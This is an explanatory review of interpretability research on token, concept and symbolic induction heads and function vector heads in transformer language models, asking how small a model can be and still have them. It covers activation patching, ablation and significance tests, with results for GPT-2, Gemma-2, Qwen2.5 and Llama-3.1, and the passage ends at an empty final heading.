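# The smallest language models with concept-level and symbolic attention heads

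## What these attention heads do and how they are found

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces that came before. It does this partly with attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier places in the text to the current one. Researchers have worked out what some of these heads do. The best-understood kind copies text one fragment at a time, and even tiny models have it. Other kinds copy the meaning of a whole word, or track the role a word plays in a pattern, whatever the word is. Most reports of these other kinds come from models with billions of parameters. How small a model can be and still have them is unsettled, partly because some searches stopped at about seven billion parameters, and partly because the usual tests can miss a weak head.

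These fragments are called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one splits into several. For example, *waxwing* can become *w*, *ax* and *wing*. All these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and refines it layer by layer until it can give a probability for every token in its vocabulary (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each candidate token. The higher a token's logit relative to the rest, the more probable that token is.

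Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, plus a component called an MLP. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that heads read from the current position and every position before it, whereas an MLP works only on the current one. So a model can detect that two distant words are the same, or mean the same, only if a head moves information between their positions.

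Model size usually means the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It is only a rough guide to the number of heads. In EleutherAI's Pythia family, the 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers and 48 heads, and the 6.9-billion model has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. But the 1-billion model has just 128 heads, a third as many as the 410-million model, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). The amount of training text also varies independently of model size. Pythia 6.9B was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, and Llama-3 8B, which is roughly the same size, was trained on more than 15 trillion, at least fifty times as many.

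In-context learning is improvement that comes from the prompt alone, with no change to the parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. One is to give the model a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and count its correct answers on new items. The other, which Olsson and colleagues used, is to compare how well the model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt used both and found that the two measures depend on different heads, so a claim that a head "drives in-context learning" means little unless we know which measure was used.

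### Copying one token at a time

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with token induction heads will tend to continue with "sat". This requires two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", the token induction head in a later layer compares the current token with those records, attends to the match at "sat", and raises the logit of "sat". The model copies the rest of the sentence by repeating this step.

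Olsson and colleagues test whether a head is an induction head by feeding the model a random string of tokens followed by a copy of the same string. At each token in the copy, the head must attend to the token that came next in the first string (prefix matching), and its output must raise that next token's logit (copying). Because the string is random, the model's knowledge of English can't help it predict the next token. The rule is somewhat abstract because it works for any pair of tokens, but in its basic form it matches and copies exact tokens.

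A standard model needs at least two layers to have token induction heads. A single head computes its attention from the current token and the token it might attend to, and it cannot take into account what came before that token unless an earlier layer has added the information. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, and the heads formed abruptly and early in every standard model with more than one layer. When they altered the architecture so that a head could mix each token with its predecessor, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they had lacked. GPT-2 seems to have a second way of performing induction, in which the first head passes on the position of the earlier "cat" and the induction head attends one place further along. There is no such clear experiment for the more abstract heads, and the evidence comes mostly from testing existing models and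 seeing which ones pass.

Exact copying fails on translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the French for "potatoes", which it spells "pommes des terre". The French splits into four tokens (p, ommes, des, terre) and the English into two (pot, atoes). If the French appears earlier in the prompt and the model has to write the English, there is no earlier "pot" to match, and copying whatever follows in the French would only produce more French. A token-by-token dictionary would not help either, because "atoes" does not correspond to any one of the four French tokens.

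A token induction head also fails on "dog cat dog, oil pig oil, sun key ?". The answer is "sun", because the third item in each example repeats the first. At "key", the head has no earlier "key" to match. Experimenters usually put a separator between the items, which the head can match, but the tokens after the earlier separators are "cat", "dog", "pig", "oil" and "key", all of which are wrong.

### Copying meanings and tracking roles

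A concept induction head deals with the first problem. Before copying "windowpane", a token induction head attends to the token "window", while a concept induction head attends to the word's last token, "ane", where the model has gathered the meaning of the whole word. The concept induction head seems to pass on that meaning, which later layers can express in English or another language. Feucht and colleagues identified these heads by their effect on the prediction of a word's second token, which is one token further ahead than token induction requires.

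*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second problem takes three kinds of head, acting in succession. The paper's prompts use random tokens such as "iac ilege iac", but the same explanation works with "dog" and "cat". At the second "dog", a symbol abstraction head attends back to the first "dog". It brings forward mostly that token's place in its example, so the second "dog" now carries a role, "A", that is the same for "dog" and for "oil".

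At the end of the prompt, where the model must answer, a symbolic induction head attends to the last item of each finished example. Those items have the role A, and the head predicts that the next item will also have the role A, without yet determining which word it will be.

A retrieval head then turns the role back into a token. It attends to "sun", the item that holds role A in the current example, and raises that token's logit. The whole circuit needs at least three layers, perhaps several more. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve, so its number of layers alone would not rule out the circuit.

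Function vector heads, which come from a separate line of work, output a compact code for the task shown by the examples in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the output of each of a few such heads over many prompts for one task, added the averages, and inserted the sum while the model was processing a prompt with no examples. This raised the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples.

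These categories can overlap. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1 70B, the symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads as the function vector heads, and overlap little with the token induction heads. Searches for function vector heads in small models therefore give some evidence about symbolic heads too.

Two of the names have other uses. In work on long documents, "retrieval head" means a head that finds and copies a passage from the text, as in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026). *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) calls a head "symbolic" if it attends to tokens based on their content rather than their position.

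The idea that heads can copy something more abstract than tokens predates most of these terms. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described a head that, given the same passage in English, French and German, attends to the word that comes next in meaning. The position it attends to jumps around because word order and token counts differ between the languages. Another head matched short phrases by their pattern. At "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across a range of such problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

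Both heads were in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The toy models in the same paper had one to six layers. Olsson and colleagues call the examples anecdotal. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they did not test how removing either head would affect the larger model. They also do not report looking for such heads in the toy models.

Researchers disagree about what an abstract head is. The two heads described in 2022 also passed the test for token induction on random strings. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a single copying rule might cover both behaviours, because a head that matches similar representations will translate if earlier layers represent a word and its translation in nearly the same way. Feucht and colleagues, however, found little overlap between the best concept heads and the best token heads. If one rule covers both behaviours, model size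 could matter even though the rule is simple, since a small model's early layers may not supply representations abstract enough to copy.

### Changing a head and removing it

Attention patterns are weak evidence of what a head does, because a head can show the right pattern and contribute nothing to the model's output. Stronger tests intervene on the model while it runs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the main method, activation patching, with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves one head's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with that head's output replaced by the saved value. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the head carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every head shows which ones carry that information.

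A patch only shows the effect of what differs between the two prompts. If the source prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same procedure would have located the parts that deal with the language of the text. Experiments on abstract heads therefore depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts from the same tokens with the roles exchanged, and scored each head by how far its patch moved the logits towards the answer that is correct after the exchange.

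Ablation is a cruder method that disables a head by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Using the average disturbs the rest of the model less. Removing any heads is likely to reduce performance somewhat, so the result needs a comparison. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes one for models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. It compares the damage from zeroing the 2% of heads in each layer that look most like induction heads with the damage from zeroing the same number of random heads.

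A head that can change the answer may still be unnecessary to the model. Patching a value from a run where the model succeeds into one where it fails tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction, or ablating the head, tests whether the model needs it to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a behaviour requires two heads at once, restoring only one does nothing, so a search by restoration will miss both. A search by ablation will miss both heads if either is enough, because removing one does nothing. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when the usual head fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

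Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that patching identifies one way to change the model's answers on average, and that other routes through the model may work equally well. Claiming that the model needed a head on a particular prompt requires further assumptions about what else stays fixed. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Yang and colleagues, who ran both patching and ablation, call their heads "sufficient and necessary". Joshi and colleagues would presumably accept the experiments but object to "necessary". This objection matters less for the question of size, because a head that can supply the role or the meaning is present whether or not the model needs it.

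### Reported, tested and present

"The smallest model with concept induction heads" could mean the smallest model in which someone has reported them, the smallest anyone has checked for them, or the smallest that actually has them. A literature review can identify only the first two.

Feucht and colleagues reported concept induction heads in all four models they examined, the smallest of which has 6.9 billion parameters. Because they tested nothing smaller, their result doesn't indicate whether a one-billion-parameter model would have such heads. The model with the 2022 translation head has 13 billion parameters, so its size is even less of a lower limit.

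Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 models as small as 124 million parameters and found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them. This result has several possible explanations. The heads may be missing, their effects may be too small to pass the statistical threshold, or several heads may share the same function, so that patching any one of them has little effect. The GPT-2 models also did poorly on the task itself, which leaves little correct behaviour for a patch to redirect. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the scale that matters could be that of the training data.

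A model can also perform poorly even though it has the circuit. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel added examples to the prompt one by one and detected the three-stage circuit operating in three model families well before the models became accurate. Individual heads grew as much as eightfold in strength between one example and ten, so whether a head counts as present depends partly on how many examples are in the prompt.

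## Symbolic heads in Llama-3.1 70B, the reference case

Most claims about how small a model can be and still have symbolic heads rely on one test, which Yang and colleagues developed on Llama-3.1 70B. This model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 in all. Yang and colleagues hypothesized what symbol abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval heads do, then designed prompts in which each kind should affect the answer differently.

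The task is to complete a three-token pattern made of random tokens. Each prompt contains two complete examples and a third that lacks its last token (2-shot), and no token appears in more than one example. All the examples in a prompt follow the same rule, either ABA, where the third token repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. Llama-3.1 70B completed 95% of 2,000 prompts correctly. Guessing at random between the two tokens in the last example would get about half of them right.

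The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on associations between particular words. Psychologists have used the same kind of rule to argue that people process symbols, most famously in a 1999 experiment on seven-month-old infants. Wessel, who later reran the test on smaller models, describes the task more modestly as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation".

### The two pairs of prompts

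If a patch changes the model's answer from "sun" to "key", the head might have carried the word "key", or it might have carried the instruction to repeat the second item. Yang and colleagues distinguish these possibilities with two pairs of prompts. The table shows the prompts with ordinary words in place of random tokens.

| Pair | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it | Answer the patch should produce |
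|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, different rule | dog cat dog, oil pig oil, sun key ? (sun) | cat dog dog, pig oil oil, key sun ? (sun) | key |
| Same rule, last two tokens swapped | dog cat dog, oil pig oil, sun key ? (sun) | dog cat dog, oil pig oil, key sun ? (key) | key |

In the first pair, the correct answer is "sun" in both prompts, but "sun" has role A in one and role B in the other. A head that carries only the word "sun" has the same output in both, so patching it changes nothing. A head that carries the role brings "B" into a prompt where the B item is "key", so the model should shift towards "key". Copying the answer from the other prompt can't explain that shift, because "key" is the wrong answer to both prompts.

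In the second pair, both prompts follow ABA, so a head that carries the role should have no effect, while a head that carries the answer should change the model's answer from "sun" to "key".

Yang and colleagues also choose the patch position according to the type of head. To find symbol abstraction heads, they use the first pair and patch a head's output at the last item of each finished example, here the second "dog" and the second "oil", because an example's rule can't be identified before that item. To find symbolic induction heads, they use the same pair but patch at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Retrieval heads also act at the end of the prompt, so the search for them uses that position with the second pair. Yang and colleagues run 100 pairs in which the receiving prompt follows ABA and 100 in which it follows ABB, and average the results.

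These positions follow from the hypothesis, but they also have independent support. Before testing single heads, Yang and colleagues patched the whole output of each layer, heads and MLP together, at every position in the prompt. With the first pair, the effects appeared in early layers at the last items of the examples and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. With the second pair, the effect appeared in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. This is the order that the three-stage circuit requires.

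The design has two limits. As Wessel points out, comparing two rules reveals only the heads that behave differently under them, so it would miss a head that is equally necessary for both. The second limit is that A is always the first item in these patterns and B always the second, so "has role A" and "matches the first item" are equivalent. Yang and colleagues build this equivalence into their hypothesis, in which an abstraction head passes on a token's relative position within its example. "Symbol" here therefore means little more than that position.

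### The causal mediation score

The score for one head on one pair of prompts measures how far the patch moves the model's preference from the original answer to the expected one:

s = [L′(key) − L′(sun)] − [L(key) − L(sun)]

L is a token's logit when the model runs normally on the receiving prompt, and L′ is its logit in the same run with one head's output patched.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model normally gives "sun" a logit of 16.0 and "key" a logit of 13.0. The difference, key minus sun, is −3.0. After the patch, the logits are 15.4 and 13.4, and the difference is −2.0. The score is −2.0 − (−3.0) = 1.0.

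Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so with a gap of 3 the model gives "sun" about 20 times the probability of "key", and with a gap of 2 about 7 times. Patching the head makes a considerable difference, but the model would still answer "sun". Real scores are about this size. At 2-shot, the strongest symbolic induction heads in Llama-3.1 70B score about 1 and the strongest abstraction heads about 0.5.

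Wessel reports that Yang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9 in both prompts. In those pairs "sun" starts out at least nine times as likely as "key", and a patch would need a score above 2.2 to reverse the order, so a single head rarely changes the answer on its own. The test detects a consistent push in the expected direction. Heads whose patches move the model the wrong way get negative scores and don't count.

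Filtering out the prompts that a model gets wrong makes sense when the model is right 95% of the time, because those prompts don't show the behaviour being studied. With a weak model, the filter leaves few prompts to analyse. Wessel found that Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B rarely reached 0.9 with fewer than four examples, even on prompts they answered correctly, and so kept every pair with two correct answers instead.

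### How high a score must be

A head with no real effect will still have an average score slightly above or below zero, because the prompts vary. With 5,120 heads, some of these chance scores will be fairly high. If none of the heads had a real effect and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 256 would pass.

Yang and colleagues address this with a permutation test, which estimates how high the best head would score by chance. For each pair of prompts, they swap the patched and unpatched values in the formula with 50% probability. A swap turns a score of 1.0 into −1.0. If patching has no effect, it doesn't matter which value gets which label, so the shuffled scores show what chance alone would produce. They then average the shuffled scores for each head and record the highest average in the model.

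They repeat this 5,000 times to get 5,000 chance maximums. They set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of these maximums exceed it, and call a head significant if its real score exceeds the threshold. If no head had any effect, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding even one significant head.

The test is strict enough that a weak head can easily miss the threshold, which matters a good deal for the small models. In Llama-3.1 70B, a small minority of heads pass, and their positions roughly match the hypothesis, with abstraction heads in early layers, symbolic induction heads in the middle and retrieval heads later. Each head has a score for each of the three roles, and these scores are largely uncorrelated across the model, so mostly different heads fill each role.

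Yang and colleagues added this procedure after the first version of their paper. That version, from February 2025, used 20 prompts for the patching, had no significance test, and selected the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind for further analysis. The overall findings held under the stricter method.

### What the heads attend to and what they carry

The patching scores don't measure where a head attends, so attention patterns provide a separate check. Yang and colleagues averaged the patterns of the significant heads over 1,378 correctly answered prompts for each rule. All three kinds of heads attend to the positions that the three-stage circuit requires. From the third item of an example, abstraction heads attend to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. For abstraction and symbolic induction heads, the pattern is sharper in the second example than in the first, so having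 one earlier example in the prompt seems to help.

To find out what the heads represent, Yang and colleagues compared their internal vectors across prompts. They took 40 sets of tokens and built four prompts from each, covering every combination of the two rules and the two possible answers. A head that represents roles should have similar vectors whenever the role is the same, even if the tokens differ, while one that represents tokens should have similar vectors whenever the token is the same. Yang and colleagues measured how well the actual similarities correlated with each prediction.

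They did this for the head's output and for the three vectors the head uses to compute it. A head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position, and where the two match, it collects that position's value. Each cell of the table gives the correlation with the role prediction, followed by the correlation with the token prediction.

| Kind of head | Output | Value | Key | Query |
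|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.19 | see below | see below |
| Retrieval | 0.11 / 0.35 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.57 / 0.06 |

The outputs fit the hypothesis well. The outputs of abstraction heads, and especially of symbolic induction heads, follow roles, while those of retrieval heads follow tokens. Retrieval heads also seem to search by role and collect a token, as the hypothesis predicts. To do this, they need the model to have already marked "sun" as the A item and "key" as the B item. Yang and colleagues assume that it has, based on earlier work on how models link entities to their attributes. The role correlation of 0.50 in the retrieval heads' key vectors is some evidence for this.

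The abstraction heads fit the hypothesis less well. It holds that they detect that the third item is the same token as the first by comparing tokens, so both their queries and keys should represent tokens. The queries do to some extent, but the keys correspond to roles much more closely than to tokens.

Symbolic induction heads could match the previous role, as token induction heads match the previous token, or they could look for the last position in each example. Both possibilities predict the same query and key similarities for three-item patterns, so Yang and colleagues used four-item patterns (AABA, ABCB and ABCC) to test them. Position correlated more strongly with the similarities (0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys) than the previous role did (0.33 and 0.29). These heads are therefore less like token induction heads than one would expect from their name. They seem to find the right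 position largely by counting along the example, but the information they collect there is abstract.

The abstraction heads' outputs also contain some information about which tokens are in the prompt. Their token correlation is 0.24, well above zero, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs do not represent roles alone. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the model probably only approximates the symbolic procedure.

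An additional experiment in the revised version leaves this open. Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell A from B using the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts made entirely of tokens absent from its training prompts. Its accuracy was 98.63% with abstraction heads and 98.10% with symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing. So part of the output represents the role in nearly the same way whatever the tokens are, even if other parts do not.

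A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, but Wessel also tested something similar by patching. Wessel took the outputs of symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into a prompt with one. In Llama-3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. In Gemma 2-2B, the gain was only about two-thirds as large when the prompts shared no tokens as when they did, and in Qwen 3-4B it was only about half as large. These heads seem to be more abstract in some models than in others.

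Roles are also less distinct when Llama-3.1 70B makes a mistake. For symbolic induction heads, the average correlation with the role prediction was 0.63 on correct answers and 0.49 on errors. For abstraction heads, the drop was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.47. Both differences were significant, but most of the role information is still present when the model fails.

Finally, Yang and colleagues disabled the heads of each kind, from the highest-scoring down, on 40 prompts that they had not used for patching. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring head in the same layer each time, or disabled heads at random, they had to remove almost every head in the model to do as much damage. The random comparison, added in the revised version, is probably fairer, because some of the lowest-scoring heads have negative scores and may have been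 lowering the probability of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues report the damage only for the rule task, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model also lost unrelated abilities.

### Token induction heads and function vector heads

Olsson and colleagues suggested that ordinary induction heads might also do a more abstract kind of matching. If so, the symbolic induction heads in Llama-3.1 70B could be the same as ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues scored each head on prefix matching, using repeated random strings as Olsson and colleagues had, and compared this with its symbolic induction score. The correlation between the two scores across all heads was only 0.11.

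They conclude that the two kinds are separate sets of heads. A low correlation shows that the two scores don't generally pick out the same heads. It doesn't quite prove that the sets are separate, because a handful of heads could score highly on both measures without changing the correlation much.

Function vector heads gave a very different result. To score a head as a function vector head, Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer show a consistent task. They then replace the head's output at the end of the prompt with its average over intact prompts, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between this score and the symbolic induction score, and concluded that function vector heads and symbolic induction heads are essentially the same. The first version of their paper reported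 correlations of 0.13 for token induction and 0.82 for function vectors, so neither figure changed much with the larger sample.

Some of this agreement was to be expected, because both scores come from patching the same position in the same task. Todd and colleagues averaged their score over many tasks, such as translation and naming a country's capital, but Yang and colleagues computed it only on ABA and ABB prompts. The correlation therefore shows that the heads that carry the role in this task also carry its task code, but not that the same heads carry the code for translation. Todd and colleagues also saw their heads attending mainly to the answers in the examples, as symbolic induction heads do, and this resemblance doesn't depend on the scores.

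Yang and colleagues also computed the function vector score at the last item of each example instead of at the end of the prompt. At that position, the score correlated with the abstraction scores (0.47) but hardly at all with the symbolic induction scores (0.06). They suggest that abstraction heads compute a task code for each example and symbolic induction heads combine these codes at the end of the prompt.

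All of these correlations come from Llama-3.1 70B. The nearest evidence for a smaller model is Wessel's experiment on Gemma 2-2B, which added a function vector to prompts that had no examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%. With the vector added, accuracy still reached 65% when the symbolic induction heads were disabled, but only 13% when the retrieval heads were disabled. The vector can evidently replace much of what the symbolic induction heads compute, as long as the retrieval heads can turn the result into a token. However, Wessel built the vector from heads that had passed Yang and colleagues' test, so the experiment doesn't show whether Todd and colleagues' method would have picked the same heads.

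A later paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), casts some doubt on how abstract function vectors are. It extracted function vectors for relations such as "opposite of" from Llama-3.1 70B and three other models, using several prompt formats. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly unrelated to vectors from multiple-choice questions. A vector for opposites taken from French prompts pushed the model towards French words, even when the question was in English.

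Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs represent the relation in the same way across formats. In Llama-3.1 70B, the top 20 such heads did not overlap with the 20 heads that had the largest function vector scores. Yang and colleagues hold that symbol processing requires representations that stay the same when the content changes and that point to content stored elsewhere. Opiełka and colleagues argue that function vectors meet neither condition.

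Even if symbolic induction heads are function vector heads, this doesn't necessarily count against calling them symbolic, because the two studies vary different things. Yang and colleagues change the tokens and keep the format fixed, while Opiełka and colleagues change the format but didn't test the identity rules. A head could easily represent "repeat the first item" in the same way for any tokens, but only in lists with the format Yang and colleagues used. The evidence from Llama-3.1 70B therefore supports abstraction over tokens, but whether this extends to formats is untested.

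### Letter strings and verbal analogies

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama-3.1 70B on two other kinds of problem, again with two examples in each prompt. In letter-string analogies, [i j k] might become [i j l], where the last letter moves one step forward, or [j k l] might become [i k l], where the first letter moves one step back. The model got all three letters right in 99.2% of the forward problems and 82.0% of the backward ones. In verbal analogies, the model has to complete "lazy :" after pairs of synonyms or "energetic :" after pairs of antonyms, and "idle" is the answer to both. It ranked the correct word above the one the other relation would give in 77.0% of the synonym problems and 88.4% of the antonym problems, where guessing would give 50%.

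As before, both tasks can be set up so that two different relations give the same answer. In both, Yang and colleagues found abstraction heads mostly in early layers, symbolic induction heads mostly in middle layers and retrieval heads mostly in later layers. The abstraction heads had much weaker effects in the verbal task, where the strongest scored around 0.1, compared with about 0.6 in the letter-string task.

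The model can apply an identity rule by copying a token from the prompt, but copying can't turn "k" into "l". In the letter-string task, MLPs had most of their effect in layers after the retrieval heads. Yang and colleagues infer that the model retrieves the letter and then changes it, which adds a step to the circuit.

The heads differ considerably between tasks. Scores on identity rules and letter strings correlated at 0.20 for abstraction heads, 0.42 for symbolic induction heads and 0.43 for retrieval heads. Scores on identity rules and verbal analogies correlated at 0.08, 0.36 and −0.10, respectively. Within the verbal task, symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so a head that moved the model toward the right answer for one relation tended to move it away from the right answer for the other. Yang and colleagues said when presenting the work that different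 tasks may use different heads for the same kind of processing. A model that fails the test on identity rules might therefore still have abstraction heads that serve another task.

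## Thirteen models tested, with Gemma-2 2B the smallest to show all three symbolic heads

The first version of the paper by Yang and colleagues covered only one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The June 2025 revision adds twelve others, which makes thirteen models in four families (M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters):

- GPT-2, from OpenAI: 124M, 335M, 774M and 1.5B
- Gemma-2, from Google: 2B, 9B and 27B
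- Qwen2.5, from Alibaba: 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B
- Llama-3.1, from Meta: 8B and 70B

Yang and colleagues first measured how well each model completed the identity rules, using 500 prompts per rule and one to ten worked examples. With ten examples, all nine models outside the GPT-2 family were nearly perfect. They then ran the patching test on all thirteen models with ten examples per prompt, up from two in their detailed study of Llama-3.1 70B. The extra examples matter most for Gemma-2 2B, which needs more than the larger models to do the task well.

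All nine models had significant heads of all three kinds, in the order that the three-stage circuit requires. Gemma-2 2B is the smallest of them. The GPT-2 models had hardly any abstraction heads, although some of their heads passed the tests for the other two kinds.

There is less evidence for the added models than for Llama-3.1 70B. Yang and colleagues report only accuracy and patching scores for these models, without showing what the heads attend to, what they represent, or what the model can no longer do when they are removed. For Gemma-2 2B, Wessel has since filled part of this gap with the experiments on function vectors and on prompts with no shared tokens.

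Wessel also repeated the patching test on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. With ten examples, the strongest abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval heads in Gemma-2 2B scored 2.1, 9.0 and 6.7, close to the scores of about 1.6, 8.4 and 6.4 that Yang and colleagues had found. The scores for Llama-3.1 8B are similarly close. Wessel used a looser rule for which prompts to keep, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how strict that rule is. Of the 208 heads in Gemma-2 2B, 29 were significant, including 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads.

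In Wessel's rankings for both models, the five strongest retrieval heads are all in later layers than the five strongest symbolic induction heads. Abstraction and symbolic induction heads are less clearly separated. In Llama-3.1 8B, the strongest abstraction head is one layer later than the strongest symbolic induction head, so it cannot supply that head with roles. It could still supply the symbolic induction heads in the layer after it, and the model has other abstraction heads much earlier. The three stages are therefore better understood as overlapping ranges of layers than as separate blocks.

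The same three stages also appeared in Gemma-2 2B when Wessel tested it on letter-string analogies instead of identity rules. Given ten examples, the model got all three letters right in 99.8% of the forward problems and 76.4% of the backward ones. The strongest symbolic induction head and the strongest retrieval head were the same as in the identity rule task, but the main abstraction heads were different.

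### Why the scores don't rise with size

The table gives the approximate score of the strongest head of each kind in the nine models, for prompts with ten examples. Yang and colleagues published these scores as heat maps, so each figure is the highest value marked on the colour scale rather than an exact maximum.

| Model | Heads in the model | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
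|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 208 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 672 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1,472 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,560 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Symbolic head scores do not consistently rise with model size. In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 they mostly fall, and Qwen2.5 72B has some of the lowest scores in the table. In Gemma-2, abstraction scores fall with size, but the largest model has the strongest symbolic induction head of any model tested. Qwen2.5 7B has an oddly high abstraction score, thirteen times that of Qwen2.5 14B.

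The larger models most likely spread role processing across more heads rather than doing less of it. All nine models do the task almost perfectly, so the larger ones must still get the information about roles from somewhere. Qwen2.5 72B has about 25 times as many heads as Gemma-2 2B, so each head may do a smaller share of the work.

Whole-layer patches in Llama-3.1 70B provide some evidence for this. In the search for retrieval heads, with two examples in the prompt, replacing one layer's entire output gave scores of up to about 5, while the strongest single retrieval head scored about 1.2. The whole-layer patch also replaces the MLP's output, so heads may not account for all of the difference. Wessel noticed that the effect spread across heads in a similar way in Qwen 3-4B as the number of examples increased.

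Models also differ in the size of their logit gaps, which makes head scores hard to compare. Suppose two models always answer correctly, but one separates the right answer from the wrong one by 5 logits and the other by 15. A head that accounts for a fifth of the separation would score 1 in the first model and 3 in the second, even though it matters equally in both.

Gemma-2 has an additional complication, because it limits its final logits to between −30 and 30. The formula in the technical report *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) is:

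capped logit = 30 × tanh(logit / 30)

The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. A rise in the original logit from 2 to 4 is therefore nearly unchanged, but a rise from 20 to 22 becomes a rise from 17.5 to 18.8, an increase of 1.3 instead of 2. As a result, a head that raises the original logit by the same amount can get a different score depending on how high the logits already are. All three Gemma-2 models have the same cap, so this is a bigger problem when comparing Gemma-2 with Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 than when comparing Gemma-2 models with each other.

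A fairer measure would divide each head's effect by the total effect available in that model. Wang (2026) does this for three Pythia models in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. Wang keeps the question fixed, changes the rule shown by the examples, and measures how far the whole model's preference shifts between the two answers. A head's score is the share of that shift it produces by itself. Yang and colleagues didn't normalize their scores this way, and the maximums alone aren't enough to do it afterwards.

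Counting significant heads doesn't solve the problem either, because a strong head raises the threshold for all the others. If a head scored 9 on all 200 prompt pairs, its shuffled averages in the permutation test would have a standard deviation of about 0.64, and 5% of them would be above 1.05. The threshold for the whole model has to be at least that high. A symbolic induction head that scored 0.8 on every pair would therefore fail the test in Gemma-2 2B, where the strongest head scores about 9, even though the strongest symbolic induction head in Qwen2.5 72B passes with a score of about 0.8.

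Yang and colleagues calculate a separate threshold for each kind of head, so strong retrieval heads can't hide weak abstraction heads. Abstraction heads have the lowest scores in every model in the table except Qwen2.5 7B, so they are the most likely of the three to be missed in a model where all the effects are weak.

The raw scores are therefore of little use for finding a minimum size. It is more useful to compare whether each model has at least one significant head of each kind, and all nine do. Within Gemma-2, where the scores are most comparable, the smallest model has the highest abstraction score. The heads don't seem to weaken at the family's smallest size, so it would be surprising if models with fewer than 2 billion parameters couldn't have them.

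### The sizes that nobody tested

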